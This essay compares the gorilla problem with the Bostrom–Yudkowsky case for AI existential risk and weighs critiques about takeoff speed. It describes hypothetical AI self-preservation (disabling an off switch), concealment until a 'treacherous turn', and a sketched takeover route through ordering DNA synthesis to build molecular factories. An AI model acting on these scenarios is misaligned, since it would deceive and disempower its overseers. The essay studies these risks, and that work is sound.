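# Whether the gorilla problem and the Bostrom–Yudkowsky case for AI existential risk are distinct arguments

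## The two arguments and what would make them distinct

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that progress in AI leads to human extinction, or leaves people with very little influence over their long-run future. Two arguments for taking it seriously are especially common. The first is that humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might come to control what happens to humans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the question this raises the "gorilla problem", and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls the corresponding argument the "second species argument". The second argument describes a specific chain of events in which a single AI system improves until it far exceeds every human, its goals turn out to be wrong, and it takes over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the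 AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to develop this account, which became the classic case for worrying about AI.

The gorilla problem might be a short way of stating the Bostrom–Yudkowsky case rather than a separate argument. Whether the two are distinct matters in practice because many people judge the danger by how fast AI is moving. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records speakers who reason that progress is narrow and gradual, with no sign of a sudden arrival at human-level AI, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore not credible. Others in the study hold that without a sudden rise, society will have time to observe, debate and respond. These speakers have a reasonable point if the Bostrom–Yudkowsky case is the only argument and it needs a sudden rise. But if the gorilla problem stands on its own, they have answered only one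 of the two arguments.

### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Russell (2019) notes in *Human Compatible* that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

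So stated, it is a question, and it becomes an argument only when someone adds reasons for answering no. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, supplies the reasons in their simplest form:

1. Humans dominate other animals primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If a "species" with greater cognitive abilities than humans comes along, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made that future valuable will go with it.
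3. AI will be that species.

These premises are only about ability. They leave open what goals the machines would have, how many there would be and how quickly they would arrive. They are also loose. AI Impacts lists objections to the comparison, including that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. Its page quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the argument as an aid to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

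Russell does not rely much on the comparison alone either. He writes that if we knew only that a takeover was possible, the only plausible response would be to try to ban general-purpose, human-level AI, which he considers undesirable and nearly unenforceable. So he looks for the reason better AI might be bad, and finds it in what he calls the King Midas problem, in which people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine achieves it. His example is a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to run trials. Switching the machine off may not help, since a machine that has to fetch the coffee will fail if someone turns it off first, and so has a reason to disable the switch. By the end of the chapter, Russell's answer to the gorilla problem includes wrong objectives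 and self-preservation, neither of which was in the original comparison.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, builds such additions into the argument itself. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people or better.) Ngo's version holds that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following come true:

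1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned: they will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards, and will trade off against human goals.
4. Once people have built such AIs, the AIs would end up in control of humanity's future.

An agent, in this sense, is a system whose behaviour is well explained by goals it pursues, and agency comes in degrees. A footnote equates the second species argument with Russell's gorilla problem. This is accurate for Russell's chapter as a whole but less accurate for the three-step comparison, which has no counterpart to premises 2 and 3. Ngo also has the least confidence in those two premises, and the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles* ranks the four, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, in the order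 1, 4, 3 and 2 (agency), from most to least confident.

Ngo gives a reason to think that the comparison does need agency. Humans came to dominate the planet partly through intelligence and partly through a relentless drive to survive and thrive. Anyone who argues from human dominance to machine dominance is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the machines will have something like that drive. On this reading, the three-step version is an incomplete statement of the four-premise version. A reader who thinks that people could lose control to systems with no drives will see the three-step version as a separate, broader argument. The phrase "second species argument" covers both versions, and much of the confusion about whether they are distinct comes from switching between them.

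### The classic case

The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument has more steps, and they come in an order:

1. Developers build an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, including the task of designing AI systems.
2. The system improves itself, each improvement helps with the next, and in a short time it becomes superintelligent, far beyond any human at nearly all intellectual work.
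3. Its goals are not what people want. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, and human values are too intricate for anyone to specify easily.
4. Whatever its final goal, the system has reason to gather resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing its goal.
5. While people could still stop it, the system behaves as they would like, and it conceals its aims until it is strong enough to win.
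6. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.
7. It uses that advantage to pursue its goal, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) condenses much of this into four theses. Step 2 is the intelligence explosion thesis, that an AI could grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast to humans. Step 3 combines the orthogonality thesis, that a mind can have almost any preferences, with the complexity of value thesis, that no short instruction such as "just make humans happy" will capture what people care about. Step 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis, that very different final goals give reason to seek the same means. A system that wants to fill space with giant cheesecakes and one that wants a galaxy full of flourishing lives both need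 matter and energy, and both would do better if they were smarter. An AI could therefore harm people without aiming to. The usual form of steps 5 and 6 comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls the moment when the system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

Yudkowsky also sketches how the second step might lead to real power. The first system that can keep improving itself rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some within seventy-two hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. It can then build faster processors and other advanced infrastructure without waiting for human industry.

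A related term is singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton. The term is neutral, since a democratic world government would qualify, and people might be glad to live in a singleton led by an AI with good goals. Yudkowsky similarly holds that whether it is good or bad for an AI to attain great power depends strictly on its goals, and that a very fast takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing". The harm in the classic case comes from steps 3 and 4, while the sudden rise in step 2 removes the chance to correct the error.

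The steps can also substitute for one another to some extent. The faster capability rises, the less the system needs to conceal, because there is less time for anyone to catch it. If capability rises slowly, the system has to keep up the concealment for years, perhaps across many versions and many inspectors. The argument also doesn't strictly need a single machine. Yudkowsky deliberately writes "agency" where others write "agent", to include groups of agents that coordinate well. The single system is the standard picture, though, and much of the later dispute is about whether the argument works without it.

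### Speed as a separate matter

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, draws the usual distinction between a slow takeoff, which lasts years, and a fast or "hard" one, which lasts months or even minutes. Russell describes Bostrom's hard takeoff as lasting days or weeks. Writers set the boundaries differently, but the argument depends on whether people have time to notice that something is wrong and respond.

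Yudkowsky explains the difference with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Everything turned on a number *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It went no faster only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, came out late. Had the prompt neutrons alone given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI the corresponding quantity is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and Yudkowsky sets out three cases:

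- With *k* below 1, the process fizzles. If *w* units of thinking yield only log(*w*) units of improvement, then reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the sequence soon levels off.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy by degrees. The economist Robin Hanson, to whom Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view, has predicted an economy that doubles in size every month to every year.
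- With *k* far above 1 and no delays, one system pulls away from everything else. This is the explosion of the classic case.

The middle case shows that progress can be fast without a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend. An economy that doubles every few months would be changing very quickly, but it could grow that fast without any sudden jump.

The comparison with gorillas has no premise about speed, and the history behind it was extremely slow. Millions of years separate the common ancestors of gorillas and humans from the humans who now decide which forests to leave standing. None of Ngo's four premises is about speed either. Ngo discusses it only under the fourth, as one of several factors that would affect whether misaligned AIs gained control, along with how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their use, and how well governments and companies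 cooperate.

"Second species" and "slow takeoff" are separate ideas, though people often pair them. The first is about who holds power over whom, and the second is about how quickly machines become more capable. If a single system became superintelligent in a week and took over, humans would be the second species even though the takeoff was fast. AI could also improve slowly for fifty years and remain a set of tools under human control. People pair the two ideas because someone who doubts a sudden jump can still find the gorilla comparison persuasive. But the pairing encourages people to wrongly treat evidence for a slow takeoff as evidence for the second species argument.

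The speed of a takeoff is also distinct from the speed of a takeover. Russell mentions the opening story of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a machine that is already superintelligent gradually takes economic and political control of the world while almost nobody notices. It is just as easy to describe a machine that improves gradually for decades and then seizes power rapidly.

### Turing and Good

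Concern about machines taking over is older than the computer, and its two strands were separate from early on. Russell traces one to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose anti-machinists fear that humans will sink to the level of beasts as their creations supersede them, and that this bondage will arrive "by imperceptible approaches". The other goes back to 1847, when Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, wondered whether calculating machines might one day work out how to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding.

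Alan Turing took up Butler's theme. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would eventually take over, much as Butler had imagined. The lecture describes multiple machines that sharpen their wits by talking to one another. It does not mention a machine that redesigns itself, a mistaken goal or a plot by the machines. Turing expected machines to overtake people quickly once machine thinking began, but the novel he cited on the loss of control describes it as gradual. In a BBC radio talk the same year he gave the second species argument in its simplest form, comparing the prospect with being superseded by the pig or the rat. He added that the new danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

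It is uncertain how seriously Turing meant it. *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on his attitude to such fears, interprets the remark about pigs and rats as a dry joke mocking alarmed newspapers, and his suggestion of turning off the power "at strategic moments" as partly a joke too. In the talk, Turing also said that the new danger "can give us anxiety", so his joking does not rule out some real concern. Still, his remarks are better evidence that the idea was circulating by 1951 than that he was forecasting a takeover.

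The idea of an explosion in machine ability came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good therefore had already connected a rapid rise in ability to the question of goals, as the classic case does.

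Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, expected giant strides in medicine every month, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also described an early, cheerful version of the singleton. He thought it desirable to have only one such machine, under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to join into one, which he called "a possible route to world government". He added that if the machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition. If so, it is hard to separate the two arguments by counting systems.

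The best-known statement of the "intelligence explosion" idea is in Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concludes that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Russell points out that later writers usually omit this proviso, and Yudkowsky's quotation of the passage stops just before it. Omitting it removes the passage's connection between speed and control, leaving only a claim about growth.

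Good therefore anticipated the first half of the classic case and hinted at the third step. Instrumental convergence and concealment came later. He even partly disagreed with the classic case, because he thought a selfish machine might decline to design a better one so as not to replace itself, though people could get around this by letting it enlarge itself instead.

### Four tests of distinctness

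People who disagree about whether two arguments are really the same are often comparing different things about them. Four comparisons are worth keeping apart.

Two arguments have distinct premises if a person could consistently accept one set and reject the other. For example, someone might expect machine intelligence to hit diminishing returns long before an explosion but still end up well ahead of human intelligence. That person can reject step 2 of the classic case and accept all four of Ngo's premises.

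Arguments can be distinguished by the causal path they describe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses this test to separate a decisive path from an accumulative one, though both may lead to the same outcome. On the decisive path, a superintelligent system directly triggers the catastrophe, while on the accumulative path, many smaller AI-driven disruptions interact and amplify each other over time.

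The two arguments can describe different outcomes. Gorillas still exist, though their survival depends on humans, while the Bostrom–Yudkowsky case often ends more abruptly, with an AI using the atoms in people's bodies for something else. But the usual definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent loss of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence, points out that Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks already included a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values over a long period. A difference in outcome therefore doesn't by itself show that the two arguments are about different kinds of risk.

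The distinction matters less in practice if the same measures would avert both dangers. If the main threat is a fast takeoff, people need to solve the control problem beforehand, because there will be very little time afterwards, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes. A slow loss of influence would leave time, and the difficulty would be getting people to use it.

The tests can give different answers for the same pair of arguments. Besides "same" and "distinct", a third possibility is that one argument is a special case of the other, meaning that every scenario that fits the first also fits the second, but not the other way round. For example, a system that becomes superintelligent in a week, has the wrong goals and takes over the world fits the classic case and satisfies all four of Ngo's premises. A thousand misaligned systems that gain control over thirty years also satisfy those premises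 but do not fit the classic case.

If the classic case is a special case of the second species argument, it cannot be more probable, because it requires everything that argument requires and more. An objection to the sudden jump lowers the probability of the classic case but may barely affect the second species argument, while an objection to misalignment weakens both. The two probabilities also should not be added together. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe of the second-species kind and a 6 per cent chance to one of the classic kind, the total is 10 per cent, of which 4 belong to slower or more dispersed versions. The total would be 16 per cent only if the two could never occur together. The classic case can still deserve separate treatment, because preparations for a slow catastrophe may work badly against a sudden one.

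The three-step comparison with gorillas fits this scheme less neatly, because it covers the scenarios of the classic case without including the reasons given for them. A person could accept every step from self-improvement to takeover because of arguments about goals and resources, and still think that the history of apes proves nothing. Two arguments can use different evidence to support the same prediction, in which case refuting one does not refute the other.

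### AI Impacts' classification

The most explicit attempt to sort these arguments is AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compiled in 2024. The first of its ten entries, "competent non-aligned agents", is that humans will build systems that autonomously pursue goals, and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Humans will also build or select these systems to be highly competent, so the systems will gain power and steer the future against human interests. The second entry, the "second species argument", is much the same as the three steps above, but it includes the ability to coordinate, along with cognitive ability, as a source of human dominance.

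The list names people who probably endorse each argument. It puts Yudkowsky under "competent non-aligned agents", Russell and Ngo under "second species", and Bostrom under both. Bostrom's first listing cites a chapter of *Superintelligence*, and his second cites a 2015 remark about why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked the off switch on humanity. The sorting suggests two arguments, but it is rough. Ngo's four premises match the "competent non-aligned agents" entry almost line for line, although his name is under "second species". The "competent non-aligned agents" entry also leaves out much of the classic case, including takeoff, concealment and the requirement of a single system. Speed has a separate entry, "loss of control via speed", in which events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices, whatever the machines' goals.

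Grace, Young and Hart caution that although each entry in their list is meant to be a different line of reasoning, the entries often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and some reason about the same causal pathway with different concepts. Readers may count some of the arguments as equivalent, depending on what else they assume. The list distinguishes arguments by their premises. When AI Impacts posted it on its blog as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with polls on the arguments, one reader objected that a taxonomy is valid only if it is usable, and asked how the types differ in what would mitigate them.

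## The view that the classic case depends on a sudden jump in capability

Some critics of the Bostrom–Yudkowsky case think it fails without a sudden jump in capability, and that an argument for catastrophe by a gradual route is a new argument that needs its own support. Two researchers who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did much to develop this view. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, separated the parts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that need the jump from those that do not. Ben Garfinkel questioned the jump itself in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

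This view starts from the observation that new technologies often have safety problems, but people usually fix them before anything catastrophic happens. The builders of a bridge, for example, have strong incentives to make it stay up. Anyone who expects AI to be an exception has to explain why this correction would fail. In the classic case, the explanation is that the first serious failure occurs in a system already too strong to stop, which is plausible mainly if the system became strong suddenly. If capability rises in small steps, people meet the same fault in weaker systems and can work on it there.

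Someone who still expects a catastrophe without a sudden jump in capability needs another explanation for why people would fail to correct faulty AI systems. They might argue that companies will keep using the systems because they make money. That may be right, but it is a claim about economics and institutions, and evidence for an intelligence explosion does not support it.

### Brain in a box

Garfinkel thinks that many classic presentations assume a particular course of events. For a long time AI has little effect on the world. Some products are useful, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images, but each does one narrow thing. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Garfinkel calls this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky. His main alternative is "smooth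 expansion", in which AI systems take on more tasks each year and individual systems slowly become more general.

To the first step of the classic case, the brain in a box adds that nothing of comparable importance came before the first human-level system. (AI products have since come into very wide use ahead of any system that matches people at everything, so this part of the picture already looks wrong.)

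This first jump is separate from the later one, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, calls the first "sudden emergence" and the second an "explosive aftermath", and criticizes the tendency to treat them as dependent on each other. The wiki page *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". Either could happen alone. A human-level program might appear without warning next year and then improve slowly for decades. Or AI might spread through every industry over thirty years and improve explosively only once it does most research.

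Most of the published argument is about the second jump. Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction both begin with a machine that is already good at designing machines. Garfinkel could point only to parts of a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson and a few paragraphs in white papers for discussion of the first jump. He recalled nothing in *Superintelligence* that directly compares the brain-in-a-box scenario with smooth expansion. The omission matters because an explosion that followed thirty years of gradual progress would begin in a world with many other capable systems, tools for monitoring them, and long experience of their faults.

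Garfinkel's interviewer, Howie Lempel, asked why a narrow system that was very good at programming AI wouldn't leap to human-level AI by itself. Garfinkel answered that research consists of many tasks. Making better computer chips, for example, involves designing them, planning and building factories, and deciding where to get materials. If AI takes over such tasks a few at a time, there is no single year in which science goes from manual to automated. Lempel also suggested that the explosion might start when one system could do more than all other AI combined. Garfinkel replied that such a system could exist only if a jump had already happened.

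The two most common reasons given for expecting a sudden jump in capability are a missing insight and an analogy with evolution. The first is that a single, fairly simple insight might separate today's systems from human-like ones. Garfinkel finds this hard to reconcile with the way AI has advanced, through many small improvements and steadily cheaper computing power. The second is that chimpanzees make crude tools and humans have gone to the moon, yet relatively few generations and perhaps few genetic changes separate humans from ancestors who could do little more than chimpanzees. If evolutionary history were compressed into a hundred years, nothing much would happen until the last year or even the last month. Garfinkel names this as the line of research most likely to change his mind, although he would want someone to show that AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way.

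The comparison between humans and other apes therefore appears in both arguments. In the gorilla problem, it illustrates how a difference in intelligence affects the balance of power. In the classic case, it is evidence about how abruptly such a difference can arise. A person could accept the first use and reject the second.

Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10 per cent. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that economic and technological change will at some point become radically faster and, if it does, less than a 5 per cent chance that the transition takes two years or less. He stressed that these numbers were not robust. The estimates rely on a distinction between fast and discontinuous change. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the same dispute, calls growth that keeps accelerating along an existing trend "continuous,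 but fast", and attributes this view of AI to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

### Which parts of *Superintelligence* need the jump

According to Adamczewski, Bostrom focuses on the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit what people want, assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski argues that the discontinuity is crucial to three claims Bostrom uses to get from the alignment problem to this conclusion.

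The first is that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. To dominate everyone, a system must be far ahead of other AI systems as well as of people. If progress is gradual, the second-best system is nearly as good as the best, and its owners have strong reason to resist. AI Impacts takes a similar position in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, and adds that a single all-important moment of deployment would arguably need a large discontinuity too. It considers such a discontinuity unlikely, because a single advance rarely gives a technology more than about ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. It found the arguments that AGI would be different uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

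The second claim is that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error. With a sudden jump, the first system that could do great harm is unlike anything people have practised on. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on what follows from gradual progress, explains that systems of intermediate ability probably give people more than one try. They also make it possible, at least in theory, to align a system about as capable as its makers and then preserve that alignment while training its successors. Developers could meanwhile test each model on "tripwire" tasks designed to reveal deception.

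The third claim is that the system will conceal its aims until the treacherous turn. If capability rises gradually, less able systems should try to deceive people and fail. Garfinkel's example is a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to hold the object. Lempel suggested that systems might not lie until they are good enough to get away with it. Garfinkel doubted this, since children lie constantly and get caught, and even a system that succeeds nine times in ten will sometimes fail. If fifty such systems each made one independent attempt, the chance that all of them would succeed is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But the attempts might not be independent, and there would be far fewer failures to find if systems waited until they were nearly certain of success.

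Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to have the wrong goals and pursue resources do not depend on a sudden jump. Garfinkel has doubts about how much instrumental convergence predicts, but they do not concern the jump. So without a jump, the classic case still provides reasons to expect misaligned AI, but it no longer explains why people would fail to notice and correct the problem.

### How large a jump the argument needs

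Adamczewski's analysis is most open to challenge on the first claim, about a decisive advantage. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a forum discussion Garfinkel held after the interview, a participant suggested that even in a slow takeoff, the first developer of a generally intelligent system might be months ahead of the second, and that such a system controlling many narrow AI tools could be far more powerful than people using the same tools. Garfinkel agreed only that he did not know how "unsmooth" progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead.

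The objection is a good one because a lead in time can become a large lead in capability without any break in the trend. Suppose that AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival then has a system about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable. Growth is smooth in both cases. A factor of 64 might not be decisive, and faster progress might also shorten the time rivals need to catch up. Still, the first claim seems to need either a jump or very fast growth. In the forum discussion, Garfinkel himself described the expectation behind the classic arguments as one of "discontinuous (or at least very fast) progress".

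Some later versions of the classic case put little weight on sudden emergence. *The Problem*, a recent restatement, argues that once AI can do the full range of human mental work it will still have its present advantages in speed and memory, so it will greatly outperform people. It also expects AI to improve itself in a feedback loop. Neither point requires that earlier systems were unimportant. Yudkowsky, according to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, argues that the question of discontinuity doesn't matter. ("FOOM" is a nickname for a very fast takeoff.)

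The same page has a reply, in a criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The critic complains that the book skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence, when people could have large amounts of AI labour to help them align the next generation. People and weaker AI systems would then work together to align each slightly stronger system, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence unaided. Although this criticism does not show that correction would succeed during the intermediate period, it supports part of the dependence view, because an author who skips that period has not shown that correction would fail.

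### Christiano and Grace without the jump

Adamczewski identifies Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts as the main proponents of an argument in which the danger still comes from misalignment but does not require a discontinuity. He says they argue that unless people solve the alignment problem before advanced AI is widely used across the economy, AI systems will cause human values to eventually fade from prominence. They seemed to him agnostic about whether to call this an "existential risk". He also discusses three dangers unrelated to alignment: misuse of AI, a greater likelihood of war between great powers, and competition that erodes what people value. None of these depends crucially on a jump, but he thinks they are rarely existential in scale.

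One reader, in a summary posted under Adamczewski's essay, noted that dropping the jump changes which gap matters. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most intelligent system and the next most intelligent, while Christiano and Grace's argument depends on the gap between AI systems and humans. The gorilla comparison also depends on the second kind of gap, since it makes no difference to the gorillas whether one human group is ahead of the others. Without the jump, the classic case looks a lot like Ngo's version of the second species argument, with many systems in place of one.

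Garfinkel accepts this point. When someone in the forum discussion asked whether several badly misaligned AI systems might keep one another in check, he answered that he wouldn't count on it, any more than endangered gorillas should count on warring human communities to balance each other out. But he doubts that people would build and deploy many such systems after years of chances to notice the misalignment.

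Two of Adamczewski's readers offered explanations for why they might. The one who wrote the summary thought that early misalignment could be obvious and still hard to fix, while the system remained "aligned enough" to be useful. The other imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, each followed by bitter political disagreement, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the two men's dispute, describes a third possibility, in which a slow takeoff would leave time to test systems and bring in governments, but political and economic competition among many actors would decide the outcome, with "no real locus of control". All three explanations are plausible, but they concern how people and institutions behave and don't come from the argument about a jump. On this point, then, the dependence view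 is right that the gradual version needs new support.

An exchange between Christiano and Hanson shows the sort of support that an argument without a sudden jump needs. Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" described a gradual loss of control. Hanson interpreted this as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for what goes wrong when someone delegates a task to a person whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. For example, a mechanic may charge for repairs that a car doesn't need. Hanson objected that nothing in the research on such problems suggests they get worse when the agent is smarter, and a cleverer mechanic is not obviously a worse one to hire. Christiano disputed the interpretation, and the exchange soon ended. Garfinkel thought a question this important deserved more than one ten-minute blog post and a five-minute reply.

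### The complaint about blog posts

Garfinkel complained more broadly that the arguments he found more plausible were also the least developed. The classic case had a book and many long essays behind it, but he disagreed with much of it. Many of the newer arguments consisted of "a couple of blog posts written in the past year", and he would not have felt comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers on that basis. He compared the classic case to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. Such flaws do not show that the theorem is false, since someone may yet repair the proof, but they leave it unsettled.

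He told Lempel and colleagues that his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from a safety failure had dropped roughly tenfold. In the forum discussion, he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He considered even this more than enough to justify a great deal of work.

The complaint that too little had been written was already becoming dated when the interview appeared in July 2020, about nine months after the first recording. Russell's *Human Compatible* came out between the two, and Garfinkel recommended it in the forum discussion as probably the best introduction to the subject, partly because it relies less on any one scenario for how AI develops. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* followed later in 2020. Since then, Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk and *Gradual Disempowerment* have described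 slow routes to catastrophe in detail. AI Impacts includes counterarguments to the first entry in its 2024 list of arguments.

Philosophers have also begun to argue about the premises in journals. Replying to critics in *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend their doubts about what they call the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but people survive because they succeed in aligning it. Their description of the story does not specify how quickly AI becomes powerful, so their doubts need not depend on a sudden jump. Scepticism about the risk has had less scrutiny, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) remark in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* on how little rigorous academic treatment it has received.

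The later works only partly answer Garfinkel's complaint about rigour. They make the gradual arguments explicit enough to criticise, which a few blog posts did not. But the most important premise of these arguments, that people would fail to correct misaligned systems despite having time, is still largely a judgement about institutions.

### Changed minds or changed emphasis

The public case for concern about AI shifted between about 2016 and 2020, away from a sudden jump in capability and towards more gradual and varied dangers. Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether it shifted because people had changed their minds.

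Garfinkel was "pretty confident" that average views had changed over the previous three years. He remembered when people interested in the long-term future thought that AGI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. He also remembered that it was an open question whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He warned that these memories might be exaggerated. The change puzzled him because new evidence could not fully explain it. He thought that Christiano's 2018 post against a fast takeoff had been influential, but saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

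Max Daniel, another participant in Garfinkel's discussion, mostly did not recognise this description. Daniel recalled that the main positions of 2020 were already visible in mid-2016, with Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on one side and Christiano on the other. By the summer of 2017, people at important organisations were saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". Most of the people Daniel knew who had considered views in 2017 still held them three years later. The field had changed because younger researchers had joined it and tended to agree with Christiano. Daniel also thought that Christiano might have held the same concerns all along and only later explained them more publicly.

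Rohin Shah, one of the younger researchers whom Daniel named, replied that Garfinkel's account matched his experience better. He also disputed Daniel's suggestion that the newcomers thought differently because they came from machine learning. Shah had been studying programming languages, and he suspected that he and the others had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Daniel accepted the correction. Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk for years, objected to the idea that critics had only recently found flaws in the classic arguments. Dai had published criticisms of those arguments, and had long been pessimistic about AI for reasons they did not fully capture.

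These are the recollections of a few people who moved in different circles, and they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose ten researchers each give a 60 per cent chance to a sudden jump, and twenty newcomers arrive who each give it 15 per cent. The average falls from 60 to 30 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. Garfinkel could be right about the average and Daniel about the individuals. People can also think a sudden jump unlikely without having abandoned the classic case. One of Adamczewski's readers had the impression that many people motivated by that case had always considered a jump less likely than not, but still worth preparing for.

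The history matters to the dependence view because when people drop a premise but keep the conclusion, others may suspect that the conclusion never depended much on the premise, or that those people were attached to the conclusion. Dai's testimony is a counterexample to the second suspicion, since Dai had other reasons from the start and did not need to find new ones when the jump came to look doubtful. Sammy Martin, also in the forum discussion, defended a more charitable version of the first, saying that the early arguments were a vague picture that people mistook for a complete case, and that later work filled in the details. Garfinkel agreed that the old and new arguments share an "intuitive core", the idea that AI systems more powerful than people, with goals that diverge from theirs, would be bad because people couldn't stop them. He did not count the jump as part of that core.

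## The view that both are one argument at different levels of detail

Neither Garfinkel's "intuitive core" nor Ngo's four premises include a jump in capability. If that core is what makes people worry, the gorilla problem and the classic case may be a single argument that some writers state briefly and others in detail. On this view, the classic case is one story about how a more capable second species could gain control, and other stories could leave out the sudden rise and the single system. The clearest version of the view comes from an exchange between Ngo and William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future.

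### MacAskill's two claims

MacAskill separated two claims that people tend to defend together:

- **Claim 1:** history will become mainly the story of AI systems, and the result will probably not be what we want.
- **Claim 2:** this will happen in our lifetime, it will happen fast and through a single dominant agent, and we can steer it.

Claim 2 is Claim 1 with four conditions added. Two of them, speed and a single agent, come from the classic case. The other two, timing and steering, bear more on whether anyone alive today should work on the problem. MacAskill treated how far people can steer a slow transition as a separate question.

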